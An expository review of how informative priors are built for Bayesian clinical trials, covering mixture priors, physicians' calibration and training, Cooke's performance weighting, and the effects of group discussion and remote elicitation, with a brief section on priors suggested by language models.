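| Returns among 100 children | Weight left on the informative part | Estimate with Beta(6, 94) alone | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 73% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 17% | 13.0% | 19.3% |

When prior and data agree, the mixture loses almost none of the informative prior's benefit, and when they disagree badly, it nearly discards that prior. The middle row is more worrying, because the informative part keeps 73% of the weight even though a rate of 15% lies well outside its 95% interval, which ends at 11.4%. The vague part is flat, so it spreads its probability over rates like 60% and 90%, which nobody expects in croup, and gains little weight from any realistic result. A vague part concentrated on rates below 30% would outweigh the informative part with less disagreement between prior and data. Trialists therefore have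 to justify the vague part as well as the informative one.

*Post Hoc Validation of Robust Mixture Priors for Bayesian Control Arm Augmentation* (2026), a conference abstract, shows how much the starting weight on outside data can matter. In a trial that added outside data to a small control arm, the estimated treatment effect was 7.6 months (95% interval 2.9 to 12.7) with a 60% weight on those data. With a 10% weight it was 6.8 months, and the interval just reached zero. Without outside data it was 5.0 months (−4.0 to 12.7). The researchers defended the 60% weight by showing that the trial's data were about 100 times more probable under that model than under the model without outside data. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a vague prior nearly always does worse in this kind of comparison.

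### Checks on any informative prior

*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* proposes three checks, which apply to physicians' priors as much as to meta-analytic ones. The first is to translate the prior into equivalent trial data, so that a reader can ask whether any similar trial exists. The prior in the worked example is equivalent to a trial with about 75 patients in each arm and an odds ratio of 0.61, and three similar but somewhat larger trials exist. The individual opinions of the BARJDM consultants were equivalent to very large studies of baricitinib, and no such studies existed.

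Comparing variances shows how soon the new data will outweigh the prior. The statistician Stephen Senn (2012) gives a blood pressure example in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*. The prior for the treatment effect has a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg, so its variance is 16. The variance of the data is about 120 per patient, so the mean of eight patients has a variance of 15, and from the eighth patient on the data outweigh the prior.

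In the worked example, the prior has a variance of 0.123. A new trial of 40 patients would estimate the log odds ratio with a variance of about 0.45. Each source is weighted by 1 divided by its variance, so the prior would have 79% of the weight in the combined estimate. In a trial of 400 patients, it would have 27%. Both percentages are easy to calculate before the trial starts, and I see no good reason to leave them out of a protocol.

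The remaining check is to report a reference analysis without an informative prior, which shows readers what the prior added but isn't neutral. Gelman (2019), in *What's wrong with Bayes*, takes an estimate exactly one standard error above zero, which noise easily produces. With a flat prior, this estimate gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive, or odds of about 5 to 1. Flat priors on the two arms' rates also put 72% of the probability on differences of more than 15 percentage points, while *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) places typical clinical effects within 15 points. A Cochrane-based prior would make a sensible second reference.

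A sceptical prior, which favours little or no effect, also needs evidence to support it. *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss* describes a Bayesian meta-analysis of 22 trials that concluded vitamin E is unlikely to affect deaths. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected that its priors gave extra weight to an effect of exactly zero without outside evidence, and so produced an overconfident finding of no effect. Bartoš and colleagues also give half of the prior probability to models with no effect, but they have data to support this: in 53% of the meta-analyses they tested, the evidence did not favour an effect on the odds ratio.

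Once results arrive, trialists can also test whether the prior conflicts with the data. Penn divides the difference between the two means by the square root of the sum of their variances. With a prior of 35% (standard deviation 10 points) and 18 responses among 40 patients, or 45%, the result is 0.79, well below the 1.96 that would signal a conflict. The prior mean corresponds to 14 responses, but on the high side the test would not flag a conflict until 24 of the 40 patients had responded. The test can therefore miss a serious mismatch in a small trial, where the prior matters most.

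### The reply from those who elicit

Researchers who elicit priors mostly reply that good published evidence often doesn't exist. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of trials in rare diseases*, explain that the MYPAN prior was based on specialists' opinions because there were no high-quality data to use instead. In the worked example, three trials of 200 patients were not enough to determine τ, and few rare diseases have even that much evidence.

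The available evidence may come from small trials at a single hospital, or may not match the new trial's outcome definition and standard care. A meta-analytic prior allows for such mismatches by widening the distribution for τ, which assumes that the old trials' errors fall in both directions and average out. Often the errors all fall in the same direction. If every earlier trial counted return visits over 14 days and the new one counts them over seven, the old rates are all too high, and the prior will be centred in the wrong place however wide it is. A physician who knows about the difference can move the centre to account for it.

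This seems to be the strongest argument for asking physicians. However, their correction is the part that outsiders can't check, and a statistician could often make it from data, for instance by finding what share of returns happen in the first week.

Building the prior from published trials doesn't remove judgement either. Someone has to decide which trials are similar enough to include and, when there are only one or two, how large τ might be. In the Alport example, the decision about τ changed the weight of the prior more than threefold. The advantage of the meta-analytic route is that a critic can see the judgement, replace it and rerun the analysis. When there are several similar trials of the same treatment, this is a good reason to start from the literature. When there is only a single small study, the prior's weight depends mostly on somebody's opinion about τ, and it may be better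 to get that opinion from several clinicians by a structured procedure than from one statistician.

Trial teams can combine the two approaches by asking experts how far to rely on earlier data. In several of the exercises that Morgan and colleagues reviewed, experts judged this instead of estimating the treatment effect. The data stay visible, so a reader who disagrees with the experts can keep the trials and change only how heavily they are discounted.

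### Priors from language models

Because a thorough literature review takes a lot of work, some researchers have asked language models for priors, as *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) did with ChatGPT. The work closest to clinical trials is *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* by Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), who obtained priors for side effects in trials run at many hospitals. They used a dataset for which other researchers had already built meta-analytic priors, and report that the models' priors could substantially reduce the number of patients a trial needs. However, a narrower prior reduces that number whether or not it is accurate, and a model may have been trained on publications about the data it is helping to analyse. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tests whether the benefit comes from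 knowledge of the subject. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors on regression problems twice, once with the real names of the variables and once with labels such as "feature 1". If the priors help just as much when the names are hidden, the model's knowledge of the subject cannot be the reason.

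## Does training make physicians' probabilities more accurate?

The MYPAN physicians heard a talk on Bayesian reasoning and did an exercise with a jar of blocks, while the croup physicians watched a facilitator fill in a form. Whether the longer preparation improves the answers depends on its content, and the evidence differs for explanations of probability and bias, a single practice question, and calibration training. Calibration training has been studied in experiments for the longest time, but none of the trial teams described so far used it.

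### Hundreds of questions with feedback

In the classic experiment, *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), volunteers stated 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with three sessions. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

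The weak carry-over is a problem for trial teams because they can't give physicians 200 practice questions about return visits after croup. They would have to train physicians on something else and hope the skill carried over. Bojke and colleagues came to a similar view in their review. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, tend to be well calibrated about the weather, but the skill doesn't extend to other subjects.

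*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an app for practising probability judgements, with thousands of questions on trivia, simple sums, politics and patterns in graphs. Users get a score after every answer and can see their calibration curve, which plots how often they were right against how sure they said they were.

The type of feedback seems to matter. Bojke and colleagues report extensive evidence that repeated feedback reduces overconfidence, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites studies in which people who only learned the right answer after each judgement did not become better calibrated. Both findings can be true, because being told that an answer was wrong teaches a physician about that case, while being told that their 90% judgements were right 65% of the time teaches them about their own confidence.

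An experiment in the same 2026 preprint supports this distinction. Three hundred people without medical expertise looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 cells, they saw the correct answer after each judgement. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an image-recognition program that was right about 94% of the time. Then they judged new cells alone.

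One group saw only the program's verdict, "blast" or "non-blast", which is nearly the same as still seeing the correct answer. After 200 rounds, their accuracy rose from about 67% to 70%, but their calibration error hardly changed. A second group saw the program's probabilities, which happened to be more cautious than its accuracy warranted, and their calibration error fell by about a third. Of the cells they gave a 90% chance of being blasts, about two-thirds were blasts before they saw the program's probabilities and about three-quarters afterwards. The remaining group saw probabilities adjusted to match the program's true accuracy, most of them close to 0 or 100%, and did not improve.

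The people who improved had become more cautious about every cell, without learning which cells deserved caution. When physicians give a prior, that kind of change would help those whose ranges are all too narrow but harm those who have good reason to be sure.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared ways of keeping people's confidence in line with their accuracy over 20 tasks. People who got feedback on their calibration stayed better calibrated than a control group, and so did people who were prompted to think about why they might be wrong. The feedback took extra time and needed questions with known answers, but the prompt didn't need known answers, so a trial team could use it when asking physicians for their actual priors.

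*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes a 1992 analysis by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their error rates. Expert bridge players get this feedback after every hand. An emergency physician who sends a child with croup home may never hear whether the child came back on someone else's shift, let alone how the return rate differs between two doses. A physician can therefore know a great deal about croup after twenty years of practice but still have learned little about how far to trust their own estimate of a rate.

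### Explaining probability and bias

In the experiments that Bojke and colleagues reviewed, telling experts that most people's ranges are too narrow had almost no effect. Longer explanations worked better if they also taught a way to avoid the bias. In one study, petroleum engineering students who learned about biases and practised considering more information became less overconfident but were as prone to anchoring as before. In another, members of the public who took interactive training on anchoring and confirmation bias showed less of both on a test afterwards.

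The most encouraging evidence comes from the US intelligence forecasting tournament in which researchers refined the IDEA protocol. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Over four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If untrained forecasters scored 0.20, trained ones would have scored about 0.18 to 0.19.

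Even emergency physicians can spare an hour for training. But the forecasters in the tournament answered many questions about events that either happened or didn't, followed the news, revised their probabilities and learned the outcomes. A physician in an elicitation gives a range for a rate once and may never learn the result. The tournament makes it plausible that brief training helps physicians, but I would not conclude more from it.

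Changing how questions are asked may improve physicians' estimates as much as training does. Bojke and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who gave a lowest, a highest and a median value separately were less overconfident than students who gave a single 80% range. This experiment supports the order of questions in the croup tool, and it is better evidence than the anecdotes behind most guidelines. In another study, epidemiologists and ecologists widened their ranges when researchers also asked how likely the range was to contain the true value. The IDEA protocol includes this confidence question, but the croup and bronchiolitis teams left it out. Both changes take a minute or two and apply directly to the question the trial needs answered, so they don't depend on skills carrying over from practice questions.

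Hardly any experiments have tested the effect of a single practice question. Support for using one comes from the experience of organisers, who repeatedly find that experts misread questions and correct themselves after trying the format. A practice question helps by clearing up misunderstandings, but one is too little to teach anyone how overconfident they are.

### Patients in a computer game

Testing whether someone expresses uncertainty correctly is hard because nobody else knows how uncertain they should be. Bojke and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling everything their participants knew. They recruited 72 students at the University of York who had a health background or were in clinical training. The students' average age was 22 and four-fifths were undergraduates, so they are only roughly comparable to physicians.

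Each student played a doctor in a computer game. On each clinic day, 6 to 13 patients arrived with the same unnamed disease. The student chose one of two pills for all of them, then saw how many recovered. After enough days, the student stated a distribution for the share of all patients who would recover on the better pill. The researchers could use Bayes' theorem to compute the correct distribution from the patients the student had seen, and compare it with the student's. They paid students an average of about £31, based on accuracy and on dropping the worse pill early.

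All 72 students first had the same training. *Design of the experiments*, the project's protocol, describes a scripted talk on probability distributions, overconfidence, anchoring, and the difference between uncertainty about an average and variation between patients. The talk also covered how the number of patients and the differences between them should affect one's uncertainty. For practice, the students then estimated the proportion of UK households that own a pet, learned the answer, and played two practice games. The physicians in the croup and bronchiolitis sessions had less preparation.

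In the main experiment each student played four games, which produced 288 distributions. In half the games they saw 25 clinic days, and the pill's success rate stayed the same throughout. In the other half they saw only 10 days, and the success rate varied a lot from day to day.

The students were about as likely to put the centre of the distribution too high as too low, with typical errors of around 10 percentage points. The widths were badly off, in opposite directions:

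| Game | What the student saw | Typical width compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 25 days, constant success rate | Nearly four times too wide |
| Low precision | 10 days, varying success rate | About half as wide as it should be |

A student sees about 240 patients in 25 days. If 40% of them recover, the correct distribution has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A typical student's would have been about 12 points, as if the student had seen only about 15 patients, so the prior would have reflected less than a tenth of the data. In the games with 10 variable days, a distribution half as wide as it should be is equivalent to data from roughly four times as many patients as it should be.

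Bojke and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their uncertainty enough to the evidence they have. About an hour after training, the same students were underconfident when they had plenty of consistent data and overconfident when they had a little erratic data. The underconfident students' intervals may have been too wide partly because the analysis treated the limits they called "very unlikely" as the ends of a 98% interval, but that can't explain their overconfidence in the other games.

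If a facilitator gives everyone the usual advice to widen their ranges, a specialist who has seen five very different cases will do better, but one who has followed 200 similar patients will do worse. It would make more sense to ask each physician how many patients their estimate rests on and how much those patients differed, and then show them the effective sample size of their answer. The MYPAN statisticians did show physicians the effective sample size.

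The game also compared two question formats, giving quartiles and placing chips in bins. Students who gave quartiles produced wider distributions than those who placed chips when data were plentiful, but the formats did about equally well when data were scarce. Two-thirds of the students preferred the chips, and 43% found the chips easy, compared with 24% for quartiles.

A further experiment tested whether students could adjust their estimates for a different mix of patients, as physicians must when a trial's patients differ from their own. Students saw 15 days with two types of patient, one with a 35% chance of recovery and the other with a 65% chance. The less responsive type made up 60%, 70% or 80% of the patients. Students first gave a distribution for a population with the same mix, and then for one split evenly between the two types. With an 80:20 mix, the correct centre of the distribution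 moves from 41% to 50%. The second answers were about as accurate as the first. However, each student gave only one pair of answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The students had also seen all the information they needed to make the adjustment, whereas a physician correcting for a different health system usually hasn't.

Finally, Bojke and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's answers makes up for individual errors. Each student gave a distribution and then saw an invented summary of a group's answers. 20% of students revised their distribution when the summary roughly agreed with it, 54% when it disagreed, and 61% when it disagreed and was also more certain. In a variant, students saw the answers of three invented individuals instead of a summary, and 53% revised if the three agreed with each other, against 24% if they did not. These reactions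 are sensible, but the students who revised had been no less accurate to begin with than those who did not. Many group methods are used in the hope that weaker judges will move towards better ones, and the experiment found no sign of that.

### How physicians do on questions with known answers

Physicians rarely state 95% ranges for quantities that somebody later checks, so most of the evidence about their calibration comes from diagnosis and prognosis. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Preferences* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases. The physicians diagnosed the two easier cases correctly 55% of the time and the two harder ones 6% of the time, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

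In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients entering hospice care would live. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, and 63% were too optimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five. The doctors with the most years in practice were the most accurate, but predictions were less accurate when the doctor had known the patient longer.

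Experience helped there but did not remove the optimism. Predicting one patient's survival is harder than estimating an average, and errors about individuals can cancel out across many patients, but a shared tendency towards optimism does not. It would put the centre of a prior in the wrong place, and training on the width of ranges would not correct this.

The nearest thing to a test in a real prior elicitation comes from Williams and colleagues and involved three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology, who helped to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Along with the quantities needed for the trial, they answered ten questions to which the organisers knew the answers, about how often the disease occurs and how often current methods diagnose it.

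The consultants had also rated their own knowledge of the existing test and the new one. Expert 1 gave the highest ratings, 5 out of 5 for both, and did worst on every accuracy measure. Expert 3 gave 3 out of 5 for both and did best. Three people are too few to prove much, but the result matches what Hemming and colleagues say about reputation and age, and it is a reason not to weight physicians by how expert they consider themselves.

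There is even less evidence that training in statistics improves accuracy. Researchers gave the students in the York experiments a numeracy test, but the group was too uniform to show whether numerate people state better distributions. Most of the croup physicians had statistical training, but nobody checked how accurate their probabilities were.

### Measuring calibration instead of teaching it

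Cooke's Classical Method weights experts by their answers to seed questions, so it does not depend on an hour of teaching making them more accurate.

The calibration score is based on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles that an expert gives for each seed question. These values create four ranges, and for a perfectly calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

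1. Count the share of true answers that fall into each range.
2. For each range, multiply the observed share by the logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected share, and add up the four results. The total is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch.
3. Multiply the total by twice the number of seed questions.
4. Look up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score.

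An expert who answers ten seed questions scores about 0.68 if one true answer falls above the expert's 95th percentile and the other nine fall inside the range, five below the median and four above it. The score drops to 0.10 if four true answers fall outside the range, two at each end, and to 0.002 if six fall outside, three at each end. With a score of 0.002, the expert has almost no influence on the result.

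The score changes sharply with performance, so the seed questions should be close to the real question but have answers the experts can't recall. Bojke and colleagues list possible sources, such as measurements that are about to arrive, unpublished data and unfamiliar figures from standard datasets. They report a rule of thumb of at least ten questions. Critics of the estimate of 1,546 judgements quoted earlier argue that it is based on a misreading of the score's purpose. In simulations, ten questions were enough to tell a well-calibrated expert from a slightly overconfident one.

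Researchers have used the method in more than 100 expert panels, mostly outside medicine. In 78 of them, the performance-weighted combination was consistently more informative and more accurate than equal weights. Those comparisons overstate the advantage of performance weights, because they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and judges the combination on the rest. In the largest such test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. However, Williams and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis in which performance weights gave narrower but less well calibrated distributions, and a 2009 analysis that found little difference.

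Performance weighting has not been properly tested in health care. Bojke and colleagues report that the elicitations that tried it used four or fewer seed questions, which is too few to distinguish poor judgment from bad luck.

Weighting also assumes that someone who does well on seed questions will do well on the real one. The evidence for this is mixed. In a study of geopolitical forecasts, past performance on related questions predicted accuracy. In the York experiments, a student's errors about the centre of the distribution in one game did little to predict their errors in the next. Students were more consistent in whether their ranges were too wide or too narrow, with a weak to moderate correlation between games.

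Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, used the method over Zoom with panels of 11, 12 and 9 experts in Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Rwanda. Most were veterinarians or biologists, and only one had trained as a medical doctor. They watched a training video on giving estimates under uncertainty, discussed it with an interviewer, and answered ten seed questions without looking anything up, such as how many Ebola cases the three worst-hit West African countries reported between 2013 and 2016. The interview took 60 to 90 minutes. The experts answered the real questions at home over the next two weeks.

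Even after the video and the discussion, the individual experts were overconfident, giving ranges so narrow that they missed the truth too often. The performance-weighted combination of their answers was well calibrated and informative on the same questions. The training may have helped somewhat, but there was no untrained group for comparison, and a lot of overconfidence remained. Judging from this study, Lan and colleagues could have fitted seed questions into a 90-minute call if their physicians had answered the trial questions later, but they would have lost the live discussion.

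### Cooke, SHELF and a mistake about units

Williams and colleagues used the three neurology consultants' seed questions to compare Cooke's method with SHELF and with equal weights. For Cooke's method, they set the consultants' weights on each question from their answers to the other nine. For SHELF, the consultants met, saw each other's anonymised answers and agreed on a distribution for each question. The error score in the table is the squared distance between the median and the true answer, and the logarithmic score depends on the height of the curve at the true answer. Lower scores are better on both.

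| | Error score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 |

On the logarithmic score, every way of combining the consultants' answers beat each consultant alone, as Williams and colleagues conclude. On the error score, however, equal weights did slightly worse than Expert 3. SHELF came out best on the logarithmic score and on a third measure, and Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. SHELF had an advantage, though, because the consultants were answering each question for a second time and could see their colleagues' answers. Williams (2022), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, extended the work with a second elicitation and again found SHELF and Cooke's method ahead.

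Expert 1's very large error score may well come from a mistake with the scale, and that possibility matters more than the ranking. Four of the ten questions asked for a number of people out of 100,000, and the other six asked for a percentage. Expert 1's answers were far from the others' only on the four questions out of 100,000, and they moved closer after the group discussed them.

Cooke's method could not account for the reason behind a bad score. It gave Expert 1 no weight in the trial's priors and split the weight 52% to 48% between the other two experts. Without the four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, at 45%, compared with 26% for Expert 2 and 29% for Expert 3.

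One practice question with a count out of 100,000 might have caught the problem before it affected the scores. Training and seed questions therefore work better together. Training removes misunderstandings that would otherwise look like poor calibration, and the seed questions measure the miscalibration that remains. Small panels should probably also check whether dropping a few questions changes the weights much, as Williams and colleagues did, and use equal weights if it does.

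### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned physicians to training or no training and then elicited a prior for a real trial from both groups. The York experiments and Sapp and colleagues trained all their participants, and each clinical workshop trained either everyone or no one. A randomized comparison would also have to test an explanation, a practice question and practice with feedback separately, because only the shorter forms would fit into a 90-minute session.

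One trial could not show whether training makes physicians' probabilities more accurate, because it provides only one true value for each question, years later. The physicians would also need to answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, perhaps from hospital audits, disease registries or finished but unpublished trials.

A study comparing trained and untrained physicians would need only about 40 participants, as many as took part in the MYPAN, BARJDM and bronchiolitis exercises combined. Suppose that untrained physicians' 95% ranges contain the truth 65% of the time and that training raises this to 80%. If each physician answers 20 questions, and each physician's successes and failures are modestly correlated (0.1), about 20 physicians in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

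The organisers would also need a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. Otherwise, training that only taught physicians to give very wide ranges would look successful.

The pill game would be an easier place to start. It has a correct answer for every participant, so it needs far fewer questions, and its protocol is public. Based on how much the York students varied in the games with plentiful data, about 25 physicians per group would be enough to detect training that made their ranges 30% narrower in those games. The game would test whether physicians can turn what they have seen into a distribution of the right width, which is the skill training is supposed to teach, but not whether they know the right return rate for croup.

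## What remote sessions and group discussion do to the answers

The croup physicians had little training, but they had 15 minutes to talk between their two rounds of answers. Afterwards their estimates were much closer together, and the typical physician was also a good deal surer of their estimate for the lower dose. Jiang and colleagues published the means and standard deviations (SDs) for both rounds.

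### Fifteen minutes in the croup workshops

| | Usual dose, before | Usual dose, after | Lower dose, before | Lower dose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve means | 9.2% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 10.3% |
| Spread (SD) of the twelve means, in points | 4.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Average of the physicians' own SDs, in points | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Weight of the median physician's answer, in imagined children | 44 | 50 | 37 | 59 |

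For the usual dose, the physicians agreed more after discussion but did not become much surer individually. The spread of their means fell by about 40%, while their own SDs fell by only about 10%. Part of the fall in spread came from Physician 4, who moved from 21.75% to 14.58%. Without that physician, the spread fell by about a quarter, from 3.0 points to 2.2.

Agreement among physicians adds weight to a pooled prior even if nobody's own range gets narrower. An equal-weight average of the twelve curves for the usual dose would have counted as much as data from 17 children before the discussion and 25 after it. The published prior, which also allows for the physicians' backgrounds, counts as much as data from 18. The extra weight from discussion is justified if the physicians moved closer because they had learned from each other, but if they were only being agreeable, the prior overstates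 the evidence by the equivalent of eight children.

The change in certainty about the lower dose is harder to justify. Physician 12's answer was equivalent to data from 39 children before the discussion and 197 after it, the most of any final answer. Physician 7's fell from 22 children to 7, which is why the average SD barely changed. Few of the group prescribed that dose, so a quarter of an hour of discussion probably produced little new evidence about it.

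The discussion also narrowed the expected gap between the doses. On average, the physicians first expected the lower dose to bring back 3.4 more children in every 100, and afterwards 2.3 more. Four of them initially put the gap above the trial's non-inferiority margin of four points, and only two still did in the second round.

### Learning or conforming

The physicians had things to learn from the discussion. Five said they were drawing on past data and their own experience, and the groups discussed how a return visit relates to the usual course of croup. A physician who had forgotten that some families go to their own doctor instead of returning would be right to lower an estimate. But a physician who had said 20% and then saw two colleagues' boxplots near 7% might have lowered the estimate just to fit in. Psychologists call this groupthink, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it would make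 the prior over-represent some members of the group.

The direction of the changes doesn't show whether physicians were moving towards their group's view. For the usual dose, six physicians moved closer to the first-round average, five moved further away and one kept the same answer, which doesn't look like a general move towards the average. But physicians saw only the answers from their own session, and the published table doesn't identify the sessions. Someone who moved away from the overall average may have been moving towards two colleagues on the same call.

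Physician 12's final answer for the usual dose has exactly the same mean and SD as physician 11's answers in both rounds. Physician 12 may have copied them, but answers will sometimes match by chance because physicians choose from a small set of plausible numbers. For example, physician 7's final answer for the usual dose matches physician 10's first answer for the lower dose, which nobody would have copied.

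In the bronchiolitis workshops, discussion made the group less certain. Lan and colleagues report that the physicians expected a slightly lower admission rate with the drug combination in both rounds, but were less sure in the second how large the reduction was. One of the facilitators had led the trial that found the benefit, so deference to the organisers would presumably have made the physicians more confident in the drugs. The physicians had raised good reasons for doubt, such as the influence of hospital resources and family circumstances on admission, though doubt, like confidence, can also spread through a group.

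Lan and colleagues plotted every physician's curve from both rounds but withheld the underlying numbers, because the 15 participants would have been easy to identify. The pooled priors differed between the three workshops, which Lan and colleagues attribute to small groups with diverse members. That is plausible with sessions of four to six people, but groupthink would also make the workshops differ, since each session would settle on its own view.

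Both teams could examine this with their existing data. If answers converged within each session while the sessions stayed as far apart as before, that would suggest conformity. If the sessions also moved closer to each other, shared evidence would be a better explanation. Three sessions per trial are too few for a firm answer, but the comparison would take very little work.

Neither team recorded why physicians revised their answers, so neither can distinguish learning from conforming. The first round was also the physicians' first attempt at using the tool on a real question, so some would probably have changed their answers on a second attempt even without discussion.

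### Discussion when the answers are known

The best test of the IDEA format comes from marine science. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements that other scientists would take on the Great Barrier Reef in the following months, such as water temperature and commercial fish catches. Only 13 of these were taken. The participants answered alone, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to eight groups. Members saw their group's anonymous answers and exchanged comments by email for ten days before answering again.

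Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The groups' ranges also improved. With every range rescaled to 80% confidence, the share that contained the true value rose from 69% to 77% for the median group. That is only one more range out of 13, but the ranges were no wider than before.

Some of the largest improvements came from correcting mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey of a reef. After seeing the group's answers, the participant apologised and changed this to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Physician 4's drop from 21.75% may also have been the correction of a mistake.

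The size of these gains matters because trials use the pooled answer. Averaging improved accuracy more than discussion did. On the researchers' error score, where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round, and the median group average scored about 0.032 before any discussion. Discussion lowered the group average's error further, to 0.027. When a group's average changed on a question, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time.

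Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in their reef study, where the median participant changed only three of 13 best estimates and seven of 13 ranges. The croup physicians, however, changed 22 of their 24 answers. They talked on a live call with two or five colleagues, whereas the reef participants read comments by email over ten days, so the reef result may not carry over to a 90-minute workshop. The physicians may also have changed more answers simply because live discussion conveys more. Earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues had mixed results. In some studies, interaction led to overconfidence or made people more alike without making them more accurate. In others, judgements improved when the discussion aimed to clear up ambiguous wording and test the evidence, and nobody had to reach consensus.

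Hemming and colleagues had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions. The 18 people who dropped out after the first round can't serve as a comparison, because they never answered again. The evidence therefore supports a second round more directly than it supports discussion.

The format was also slow, taking five weeks from the opening teleconference to the last answer. About a quarter of those who answered in the first round dropped out before the second. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace the five-week process.

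### In a room or alone at a screen

Researchers have randomly assigned people to in-person or unattended online elicitation at least twice. In the larger experiment, *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019) asked students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst 20 questions on subjects they knew something about, including the wait for a library lift at a given time and the opening-weekend takings of a film. An interviewer questioned 39 students in person, and 34 filled in an online form.

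The students gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The true value fell outside the range 55% of the time in person and 51% online, a difference well within chance, and accuracy was also about the same. The online students took a median of 36 minutes, against 90 in person. The in-person students were very overconfident even though the interviewer had used the standard remedies, such as asking what could make the true value fall below the student's lowest figure. This is discouraging because facilitators of medical workshops use much the same approach.

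These results cover only seven of the 20 questions, because Baker and colleagues had to drop the other 13, mostly because of problems with the online form. For eight of the dropped questions, the true value lay outside the scale the form first displayed. Students could extend the scale but tended to stay within it, and their answers were less accurate. For four of those eight, the form also asked for answers in minutes although the true value was under four minutes. An interviewer would have let the student answer in seconds.

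Baker and colleagues discovered the scale problem only because they later learned the true values. Trial teams don't have true values to check against, so they could build a badly anchored prior and never notice. Asking physicians for their own lowest and highest values before showing any scale, as the croup tool did, avoids this particular problem.

The other experiment is the one in which Grigore and colleagues questioned general practitioners about patients with fatty liver, either with a facilitator or by email. Nobody knew the true answer, so it can't show which format was more accurate. It does show how misleading a pooled result can be:

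| | With a facilitator | By email |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 8 | 7 |
| Average time, including training | 10 min 26 s | 13 min 30 s |
| Average width of a doctor's range | 38 points | 47 points |
| Mean of the pooled answers | 39% | 36% |
| SD of the pooled answers | 20 points | 15 points |

The doctors who answered by email were individually less certain than those who answered face to face, but their pooled distribution was narrower because their best guesses were closer together. The email prior carries about as much information as data from nine patients, and the face-to-face prior about as much as data from five. The abstract's statement that the email estimates contained less uncertainty is true only of the pooled result. With seven or eight doctors per group, chance could explain all these differences. Four of the eight doctors in the face-to-face group also rated their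 statistical knowledge as good or very good, compared with none of the seven in the email group.

Jiang and colleagues cite this experiment in their primer for rare-disease trials, where they write that in-person workshops tend to take less time than other formats. But the doctors in the experiment had individual sessions, which were about three minutes shorter face to face. The Massachusetts students took more than twice as long in person.

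Baker and colleagues mention three analyses that compare formats across many elicitations about the future cost of energy technologies such as solar and nuclear power. The results were mixed. One analysis pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts and found that those who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by post. Interviewers may have reduced the experts' overconfidence, but each elicitation used only one format, so differences in wording or background material could also explain the gap. In the fatty-liver experiment, the in-person ranges were narrower.

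If the format does affect the width of the ranges, mixing formats within one panel would be a mistake, because a statistician couldn't tell whether a narrow range reflected the expert or the format. Morgan and colleagues found a trial team that let each expert choose between an interview and an online form, and they advise against this because the answers would not be equally reliable.

Both experiments compared face-to-face interviews with no interviewer at all. Nobody seems to have tested live video calls against face-to-face sessions on questions with known answers. Most of the benefits that Morgan and colleagues attribute to face-to-face interviews, such as the chance to ask what a question means, should also apply to video calls, since the interviewer is still there to respond.

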